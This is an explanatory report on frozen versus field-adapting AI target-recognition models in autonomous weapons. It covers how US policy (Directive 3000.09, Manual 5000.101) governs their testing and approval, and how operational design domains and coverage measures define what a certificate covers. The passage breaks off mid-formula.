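# Frozen and field-adapting AI models in weapons: how each can be tested, certified and kept reliable

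## What does it mean to freeze a weapon's model?

Some weapons now carry an AI model to recognise targets in camera images. An AI model is software that engineers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Freezing the model means that its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an image, do not change while the weapon is in use. The weapon can still turn, track a moving vehicle and dive as its camera images change, but its model processes every image with the same parameters. Broadly, developers can either let the weapon adjust its own model from what it senses, or freeze each version for one mission and load a newer version before the next. The choice matters most for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, because no operator can then correct a mistake that the developers and testers missed.

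Weapons with no link to an operator are already in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage found a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. They believe an operator set a course for a particular site, the drone used stored terrain images to stay on course, and its software then selected the object to hit, such as a propane tank. This account comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but not the one in the drone used in this attack.

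### Parameters, training and inference

Mathematically, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters: y = f(x; θ). The input x might be one camera frame, and the output y might be a box around part of that frame with a score of 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". The symbol θ stands for all the parameters, often millions of them.

Training is the search for values of θ that produce few errors on a set of examples. In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ to bring the outputs closer to the labels. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes two other families: unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, and reinforcement learning, which relies on feedback from the environment on the system's actions. The training data can be quite specific. The developers of the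 P1-Sun Long, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, used more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions to build its guidance for the final approach, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026).

Inference is the use of the finished function. A new image goes in, a result comes out, and θ stays the same. In onboard inference, a computer inside the weapon does the calculation, with no server on the ground. Inference takes far less computing power than training, so a computer that costs a few hundred dollars can be enough. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets to suit cheap chips, and can retrain them quickly.

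To estimate how well a model will do, developers commonly split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test images are new to the model, but they have the same seasons, cameras and types of camouflage as the training images. A good score is therefore evidence about similar inputs, but much weaker evidence about performance under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Snow, a new camera or a metal cage welded over a tank could cause such a shift. Freezing prevents the model from adjusting to the shift during the mission, though it doesn't cause it.

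### Why a weapon may have no link

In Ukraine the main reason is jamming. Both armies flood radio frequencies with noise to cut drones off from their operators. CSIS estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of drone attacks reach their target under manual control, compared with around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, which needs neither a stable link nor a skilled pilot. In most of those attacks a person had still chosen the target. Removing the radio altogether also makes a drone harder to detect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the standard Molniya, the cheap Russian drone behind the Zaporizhzhia attacks, can be detected by its transmissions, while the version without an antenna emits nothing for Ukrainian detectors to find. Ukrainian analysts also found no components for operator control in another Russian drone, the V2U.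 In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS judges that Russia has likely used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon.

A weapon can also fly beyond the range of its radio. The Russian 12VVP drone flies up to 150 km but communicates over only 30 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Discovered a Drone Likely to Serve as a Repeater*. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last kilometre in a little over three seconds, which leaves an operator hardly any time to study a picture and respond. Many of these weapons are also cheap and expendable, and providing each one with a long-range radio, a relay aircraft and a trained operator would cancel much of the saving.

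Not every weapon operates without a link to a human operator. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it, as needing an operator's approval to strike. Even so, onboard guidance has come to be used on a large scale. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine used that many Hornets over three months, with AI guidance and targeting in most of the strikes. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km.

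### What a learned model changes

Weapons that could not be recalled after launch existed long before machine learning. Homing torpedoes in the Second World War steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers, and a fire-and-forget missile needs no further instruction once it leaves the aircraft. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, quotes the US delegation to United Nations talks on decades of "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told the same forum that autonomy had already been used "sensibly" to identify targets and determine when to engage them.

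An engineer could write down an acoustic torpedo's rule in a sentence and use the physics of sound to predict its behaviour at untested distances. A learned model's rule is spread over its parameters, and engineers have no comparable theory for predicting its behaviour in untested conditions. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's test office, says that small variations in input can produce chaotic changes in output, so testers cannot safely interpolate between the conditions they tried. However, a learned model can be far more selective. A torpedo that follows propeller noise will also follow a hospital ship, whereas a good model with a camera may be able to tell a tank from a bus.

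A learned model is also easier to replace than a mechanical seeker, because a new one is only a file. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) therefore describes machine learning as more like a continuing service than a product an army buys once. That description fits poorly with a weapon that may be stored in a depot for a decade.

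### Four arrangements

A hypothetical loitering munition will help to compare the options. It searches an area for armoured vehicles for 20 minutes. It has no communications link, so nobody can watch it, correct it or call it back. It may sit in storage for years before its only flight.

Its developers could arrange matters in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | When | What evidence describes it |
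|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen for life | The developer | Only before fielding, the point at which the weapon becomes available for operational use | The original test results, for as long as the weapon stays in service |
| Frozen in each mission, replaced between missions | The developer or a support unit | Before the next use | Test results for the version now loaded |
| Bounded adaptation | The weapon's own software, for a few parameters and within limits that people set in advance | During the mission | Tests across the whole permitted range |
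| Open-ended onboard learning | The weapon's own software | At any time in use | Tests of the starting model and of the learning method, plus any later monitoring |

A model frozen for life is the simplest to reason about. Every munition in the stock has the same parameters θ, so a software test on one unit applies to all of them. The test report remains accurate for the model, but it may become a poor guide to how the model performs on the battlefield.

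Replacing the model between missions keeps that advantage within each version. Since the example munition flies only once, updates have to be installed on units still in storage. Each new version also needs its own evidence, because a version that recognises a new tank may have become worse at ignoring tractors.

With bounded adaptation, most of θ stays fixed and a small set of values, φ, can change during flight. The software might change them to adjust for glare or a crosswind. Testers then have to check f(x; θ, φ) for every φ the limits allow. That is more work than checking one fixed model, but testers can still define the task when there are only two or three adjustable values with narrow ranges.

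A weapon with open-ended onboard learning has no fixed model. Its parameters come to depend on everything it has sensed, so two identical units that fly over different villages end up with different models. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense warns that test results for such a system provide "only a snapshot". In its example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Observers might barely notice the change until the vehicle came to other brown terrain. The department also says that a trustworthy learning system could have significant advantages over static ones, which respond predictably to an enemy's actions. It adds that such systems are not yet widespread.

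The example munition would gain little from the open-ended option. Nobody can confirm during its 20 minutes whether a detection was right, so it has no labels to learn from, and the impact destroys whatever it has learned. A reusable aircraft that returns with its recordings would gain much more.

Governments have begun to negotiate over this choice. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, would have states ensure that such a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Mission parameters are presumably things like target types, search area and duration, which are different from a model's θ. Onboard learning could therefore widen what the model counts as an armoured vehicle without changing the instruction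 "attack armoured vehicles". The word "significantly" also seems to allow bounded adaptation. The draft binds nobody so far, and talks in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### From training to impact

If the developers freeze the example munition's model for life, people have the most control over it during training. They choose the images, decide whether a police armoured car counts as an armoured vehicle, and set the score above which the munition will attack. They can reverse any of these decisions by training the model again.

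Next, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), independent testers should test the model, including on samples chosen to find the limits of its performance. Officials can then approve the weapon, restrict it to certain conditions or send it back, and lawyers check whether their state can use it lawfully. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, governs much of this stage. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

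Then the munition goes into a depot, where its model's parameters stay the same for years while the enemy buys new vehicles and paints the old ones differently. The owner's plans for the munition can also change. The US Air Force acquired the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and operators later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People can still withdraw the stock, retest a sample, narrow the conditions of use or, if the design allows it, load a new model, which would be a move to the second arrangement.

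A commander decides whether, where and when to fire a munition, and those decisions may do more to protect civilians than any property of its model. A munition fired over a busy road may endanger many more people than one with a worse model fired over an empty training ground.

After launch, human control of the individual munition ends. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through human–machine interaction during use. A munition without a link loses the last entirely, and the other two persist only as settings, such as a timer, a map boundary, a list of target types, and perhaps a self-destruct mechanism. Some designs add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor can override the main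 software near a safety limit.

Impact usually destroys the munition's onboard record. The owner may learn from another drone's video whether the munition hit a tank or a tractor, or may never find out. The enemy sometimes learns more than the owner does. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Meduza reported that the computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of targets its makers had trained it to recognise.

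### Is testing before launch the only control point?

One argument for freezing a model and testing it heavily is that pre-launch testing is the only control point for a weapon nobody can reach. This is nearly right for a single munition in flight, because no human decision can alter it and any problem people missed beforehand will be found too late. But testing only produces evidence. People exercise control when they use that evidence to decide whether to approve the design and, later, whether to launch.

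The claim is weaker for a fleet. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is roughly 110 a day, and if the first week's strikes reveal a fault, commanders can stop launching and engineers can retrain the model for the munitions still on the ground. The Pentagon's test office calls for assessment to continue after fielding. But because identical frozen models make the same mistakes, every launch under similar conditions risks repeating a fault until someone notices it, which may take a while if the munitions leave no record.

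Onboard limits are the other exception, because people set them before launch but they act after it. They can confine an error to 20 minutes and a few square kilometres, but they do much less to prevent a wrong choice of target within those limits. If the model misclassifies a tractor in the search area as an armoured vehicle in the twelfth minute, neither the timer nor the map boundary will stop the attack.

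## What does US policy require before fielding?

The Department of Defense's main rules for weapons like the example munition are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, but it requires developers of an autonomous weapon to produce evidence of how the weapon behaves and, unless an exemption applies, to get approval from senior officials twice.

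The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads this as requiring a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a munition with no link to its operator can meet it. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but Sayler's reading fits the text better. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 revision, and CSIS pointed out before that revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*,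 that it had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets after activation without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. The example munition searches an area for any armoured vehicle, so it is autonomous and needs senior approval.

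Suppose instead that a spotter sees six tanks on a road, and the crew times the launch so that the munition's camera switches on only above those six. The Department of Defense would treat a munition built solely for that use as semi-autonomous, like older fire-and-forget missiles, and exempt it from the senior reviews. The hardware and the model could be identical in both cases. A munition that also has a mode for searching on its own doesn't qualify for the exemption, and commanders need specific approval to use an exempt munition to search on its own.

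The other exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some jammers. Supervision means that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which nobody can do for the example munition. All of these exemptions lift only the senior reviews, and the testing rules still apply.

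The directive does not cover mines. A mine with a camera and a frozen model might wait for months without contact with an operator, longer than any loitering munition goes unsupervised. Treaties and other US policies restrict some mines, but a developer would not have to test the model as this directive requires. The directive does not define "mine", so it is unclear how the department would classify a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a tank.

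### What must testing show?

Under paragraph 1.2.a, testing, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will meet three requirements. It should work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It should finish engagements within the time, area and other limits commanders intended; if it cannot, it should break off or ask an operator for more input. It should also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

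The requirement concerning "adaptive adversaries" is hard for a frozen model to meet. Testers can paint tanks in new colours, hang nets over them and put out decoys, but an enemy who has seen the munition at work may use a countermeasure the testers didn't try. The model cannot respond until somebody retrains it. The word "practicable" limits the requirement, so testers don't have to try every countermeasure anyone can imagine.

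The limits on time and area are easier to meet. The example munition cannot request input, so it has to break off the attack, and its timer and map boundary can make it do so. The timer and boundary won't protect the tractor inside the area. Senior officials address that risk in a separate check, where they verify that the design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets.

For robustness, the department wants the risk of unintended engagements kept at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The department does not demand zero errors, and the directive gives no number for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

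Section 3 requires suitable testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, which are done under realistic conditions of use. The testing must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools wherever feasible. The operational test office can also order extra tests for each new "operating state", and for the whole system if the possible transitions between states change.

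That vocabulary suits software with distinct modes, such as search, track and attack, better than it suits a neural network. Retraining a network could make the munition start attacking tractors without adding a mode or changing the order of the modes. Testers would still have to check the new version under the general rule, but they would miss the fault if they checked only its modes.

### Two reviews and a waiver

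The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They look mostly at the design and test plans, along with a preliminary legal review. The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then verify that the testing and training have produced the promised results. A full legal review must be complete by then.

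In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews. The waiver covers the review requirements in section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c of the directive, but not the tests in section 3 or the separate duty to conduct a legal review. An urgently needed munition should therefore still be tested, but the three officials need not see the results before troops start using it.

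According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gives the department 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver in writing. The notice must include the rationale, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029. Basumallik and colleagues would also like the department to notify Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise persist for years without Congress looking at it again.

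### The directive assumes that someone will update the model

The directive's rules on reprogramming are more relevant to whether to freeze a model than its more often discussed requirements for human judgment and senior review. Under section 3.b, testers must confirm that an AI-enabled weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For a learned model, this presumably means retraining it on new examples and loading the result.

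Paragraph 4.1.d also requires the senior officials to verify, before fielding, that tests have shown reprogramming to be fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour found in later operations, and that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the environment, in the data the weapon receives and in how people use it. The drafters evidently expected some faults to appear after fielding and wanted somebody to be able to fix them, so these requirements would make little sense for a model that its developers never intended to change again.

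The example munition could comply if "the system" means the type of munition, together with the stock in the depots and the people who maintain it. This is the more natural reading. Nobody can monitor or reprogram the munition during its 20 minutes in the air. If the requirements applied to each munition in flight, no autonomous weapon without a link could pass, and nothing else in the directive suggests such a ban.

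On that reading, the munition needs at least a port through which a technician can load a new model. Retraining may take days, but installation could take much longer. If connecting, loading and checking one munition takes a crew 15 minutes, updating 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, or about a month for ten crews working eight-hour days. The directive gives no figure for "rapidly", so the reviewers would have to decide whether a month is fast enough.

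Monitoring is harder because impact destroys the munition's own record. The owner could still collect video from reconnaissance drones, examine wreckage, follow intelligence about new enemy vehicles and fire a few munitions from the stock at a test range every year. The owner might learn from these sources that the enemy has started fitting cages to its tanks, but would learn much less about what a munition's camera recorded just before the munition targeted a tractor. The reviewers could accept this kind of monitoring, though it would be weak.

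A sealed munition with its model in permanent memory is a harder case. Its maker could argue that engineers can retrain the algorithm for the next production batch, which arguably satisfies the wording of section 3.b. But this would not correct the munitions already in storage, and it is hard to reconcile with the "timely correction" in paragraph 4.1.d. A waiver for urgent need could remove the conflict with 4.1.d, but the stored munitions would still have the old model. The directive therefore leaves plenty of room for a model that is frozen only during each mission, but very little for one that can never be updated.

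### When does a change require a new review?

Every change after the initial operational tests requires some retesting, but a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. The modified version then needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not define "substantially", so whether a new review is needed depends largely on how broadly officials word the original approval.

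A plan to use a frozen model against a new target, such as radar stations, or in a new environment, such as Arctic snow, could require a new review even though the algorithm never changes. The rule applies to modified versions and variants of a weapon, so it is doubtful that it requires a new review when the enemy covers its tanks with cages but the munition stays the same. The monitoring rules could still lead to more tests, and commanders must use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. But nothing clearly requires the three officials to review a munition again as its model becomes outdated. This seems a real gap, since becoming outdated is the main weakness of a model that nobody updates.

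A between-mission update always needs retesting, but whether it needs a new approval depends on what changes. Adding images of caged tanks to the training set would probably stay within the original approval, because the target is still an armoured vehicle and the munition does the same job. Adding fuel trucks as targets would probably need a new one. Swapping one kind of neural network for another falls between these cases. Officials could avoid repeated reviews by approving a class of models in advance, on condition that each version passes an agreed set of tests. Otherwise, a model that troops need within two weeks would have to go through two rounds of senior review, which would defeat the purpose of most updates.

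Bounded adaptation fits this test fairly well. If the original approval covers a stated range for the adjustable values φ, those values can change within that range without making the munition a modified version. Widening the range would be a modification, and engineers would have to retest the weapon. They might also have to seek a new review if the wider range took the weapon outside its approved scope.

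The directive doesn't mention onboard learning, so it neither prohibits a weapon from changing its own parameters without limit nor explains how to approve one that does. The triggers for review work only if somebody knows a change has happened and compares it with the earlier approval, but the example munition might change at minute 12 and attack at minute 13. If it learned to accept tractors as targets, its actual targets would differ from the approved ones, but the directive refers to *intended* target sets, and nobody would have intended to include tractors.

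A developer could ask officials to approve the learning method itself as the weapon's algorithm. Each new set of parameters would then be a product of the approved system, not a change to it. Testers would need evidence about all the models the method might produce, including their "unanticipated emergent behavior", which section 3 already requires them to analyse. A more cautious official would treat every parameter update as a change that needs testing, which is impossible between minute 12 and minute 13. This reading is closer to the purpose of the retesting rule, and it would probably block open-ended learning in a weapon that nobody can reach, even without a ban.

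### What does the 2024 testing manual add?

The directive leaves much of the detail to other documents. In December 2024, the Department of Defense's operational test office issued Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which provides some of that detail for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Its most concrete addition is a rule requiring four datasets. Developers use one to train the model and another, from the same population, to tune it. They share a third with testers so that both groups measure the finished model in the same way. Testers must also keep a fourth, independent dataset that the developers never see. It shares no examples with the other three and includes inputs unlike those in training, to show how the model performs when conditions change. For the example munition, this dataset might contain tanks under snow, burnt-out tanks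 and farm machinery from another country.

The manual also allows, but does not require, testers to enlarge the independent dataset over time. This would help with between-mission updates, because examples the last version got wrong could be added to the test for the next one. The manual warns that repeated training runs on identical data may produce different models. The previous model's test results therefore can't be assumed to apply to a retrained one, even if the developers changed only a few images.

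Some provisions cover problems that testing the model alone would miss. Testers must consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware, which matters when a model developed on a large computer will run on a cheap chip in a drone. They must also test the model's resistance to attacks, such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to deceive it.

After fielding, the programme manager needs a plan for updating the AI and a list of criteria that trigger further testing. The test organisations must help to detect drift in the data and support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. A depot crew could reinstall an earlier version in the example munition. Once the munition is airborne, only a system already on board could switch it to a safer mode, and that system would have to recognise the problem by itself.

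The manual goes slightly further than the directive on learning systems. It applies to "adaptive algorithms", and testers must describe how behaviour emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs. They must also record when and how often models are trained, including during test events. However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. The only detailed procedures would therefore not cover a drone that learned by trial and error in flight. They also seem to exclude a drone that was trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

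The manual also sets no pass mark, so each programme decides what scores are sufficient. Testers must report measures such as precision (the share of the model's "armoured vehicle" detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real armoured vehicles the model finds).

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the department's original 2012 directive, testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In the 2023 version, they "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so. The new wording seems weaker because it replaces a guarantee with a judgment, and the people who make that judgment work for the department that wants the weapon.

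Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The critic Michael Klare saw it as a green light to programme managers, according to another Breaking Defense article. Some officials had understood the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Horowitz and Klare can both be right, because telling those officials how to get approval could encourage new programmes without relaxing any rule.

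The new wording, "sufficient confidence", describes more accurately what testers can offer, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a learned model will behave correctly on every image it may encounter. The 2023 text also keeps the old word in section 3, which presents testing as a way "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The directive sensibly ties the standard of testing to the consequences of an unintended engagement, but it states no minimum for "sufficient". One programme could run 30 trials and another 3,000, and both could claim sufficient confidence.

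The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, described a weapon that acts without intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version also drops the word "human", but this matters less than it seems to because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### What might change?

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December there appears to be no public report of the update, although the Pentagon may have issued it without publicity. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it need not do so in public.

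The memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption, and Democratic senators such as Ruben Gallego worry that the Pentagon will rush the revision. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Alongside faster adoption, the White House wants all AI in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The example munition would fail if the revised directive applied that definition to each weapon in flight, but it could pass as it does now if the definition applied to the whole stock.

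Analysts outside the government disagree about which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Developers may change such software far more often than the model in a munition, so officials would have to decide much more often whether a change is substantial.

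Congress may add its own requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act that includes rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and add testing criteria. The operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

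For frozen models, the repository could be the most useful part, because one unit could warn every other unit with the same version by filing a report. But a munition that explodes out of sight would leave little to report.

Other parts of the draft could cause more trouble for weapons without a link. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send adequate monitoring data to their controllers and keep records of how they selected targets. The example munition does none of this after launch. The final wording might still allow it, for instance by counting a timer as a way to terminate. As described, though, these rules would be much stricter than the 2023 directive, even as the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik and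 colleagues add that the draft doesn't address the waiver for urgent need, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use one. The House committee's version is less detailed and would give the department a year to update its policy.

None of this appears to be law yet. A motion to advance the Senate bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another attempt to bring the bill up on 27 July. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not been enacted by then.

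The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it in initial operation by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities to the command if no legislation follows.

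## What conditions does a certificate cover?

A weapon's original approval, or certificate, is most useful if it names a version of the model and the conditions in which testers judged that version good enough. Engineers call these conditions an operational design domain. For the example munition, the domain might include farmland in daylight but exclude towns and snow.

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. The engineering body SAE International defined it in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, adds that these conditions can include limits on place, environment, time of day, and type of traffic or road.

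### From cars to a single component

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, sorts driving conditions into three classes. Scenery covers things fixed in place, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each class has narrower attributes with objective limits. If a car can handle only light rain, for example, its domain should include a numerical limit, such as less than 2.5 mm an hour. Limits can also depend on each other, so a car's top speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

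Under the standard, a developer who names a broad category accepts everything in it. If the munition's domain listed "farmland", it would include fields full of tractors at harvest time unless the developer excluded them.

ISO separates the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. For the munition, that is the battlefield. ISO acknowledges that in practice no design domain will cover everything that happens in the target domain. A branching list may also be too simple a structure for describing a design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex domains need something more general than a tree, so that engineers can record how the things in a scene relate to each other.

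In its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to define one domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for each machine-learning component. The component's domain adds conditions that affect its sensors, such as image brightness and blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the system's. The example munition might fly in fog even though its recognition model works only when visibility exceeds two kilometres, so something else would have to stop it attacking in fog.

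Pai and Escorihuela (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, contrast their data-centred approach for aircraft with the scenario-based one that developers use for cars. Developers have few instructions for deriving the component's domain from the system's, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). EASA's concept paper is also only guidance. The agency opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

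### How engineers build a domain

Engineers first choose the dimensions, the conditions that could change how well the model works. For the munition these might be terrain, weather, light, countermeasures, distance to the target and camera blur. EASA wants specialists to review the list, presumably because no calculation can show that it is complete. The engineers then set a range for each dimension and record where one dimension's range depends on another. For example, the munition might accept targets up to 800 metres away in clear air but only 300 metres in rain.

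Next, they divide each range into bins and count how many training and test images fall into each combination of bins. Empty combinations are gaps, and even a small domain can have many. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its domain has only five variables, but with fine bins they make 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced these to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the system's previous advice. A database of 1.97 million simulated states filled 6,455 of them, or 3.36 percent.

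They then discarded combinations that physically could not lead to a near miss. In the five seconds before the closest approach, an aircraft climbing or descending at the maximum 3,200 feet a minute can close a vertical gap of only about 270 feet. A near miss means coming within 100 feet vertically, so testers can ignore aircraft that are more than about 370 feet apart vertically at the start of those five seconds. They also dropped cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart. That left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.62 percent. Such low coverage is not surprising, because the simulations were made for other purposes. The list of gaps is more useful to engineers than the percentage, because they can turn it into new simulations.

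Engineers also check whether the data contain each condition in realistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the expected share of each condition, P(x), with its share in the data, Q(x), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero when each condition's share of the data matches its expected share in use. European guidance sets no pass mark, so the researchers propose a scale on which a value below 0.05 is excellent and 0.5 or more is a fail. Suppose planners expect 60 percent clear weather, 30 percent rain and 10 percent snow, but the munition's images are 85 percent clear, 14 percent rain and 1 percent snow. D is then about 0.25 with natural logarithms, and on this scale the developers should collect more images of rain and snow.

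Finally, engineers decide what the system must do when it leaves the domain. Guidance from the University of York says an automated vehicle should detect that its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. ISO wants testers to try scenarios inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. A car can slow down and stop, while the munition could break off its attack and circle until its timer runs out, or crash somewhere empty. It can check its clock and position, but it may be unable to tell that the vehicle below has an unfamiliar cage. Software that detects unfamiliar images can help, though it also makes mistakes.

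### The example munition's 120 combinations

Suppose the munition's domain has four terrains (farmland, woodland, town and mountain), three kinds of weather (clear, rain and snow), two light levels (day and night) and five countermeasure conditions (none, camouflage net, metal cage, smoke and nearby decoys). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations. The developers have images from four sources.

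| Source | Terrain | Weather | Light | Countermeasures | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer trials | Farmland, woodland | Clear, rain | Day, night | All five | 40 |
| Winter trial | Farmland | Snow | Day | None, net | 2 |
| Town footage | Town | Clear | Day | None, cage, smoke | 3 |
| Mountain exercise | Mountain | Clear | Day, night | None | 2 |

The images cover 47 combinations of conditions and miss 73. The developers have no image of a town at night, or of any terrain in snow at night. A checklist of the 14 individual conditions would still show full coverage, because each condition appears in at least one image.

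*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure that reveals these gaps. Engineers count the different sets of t conditions that occur together in the data and divide by the number possible:

CC_t = |D^t| / |U^t|

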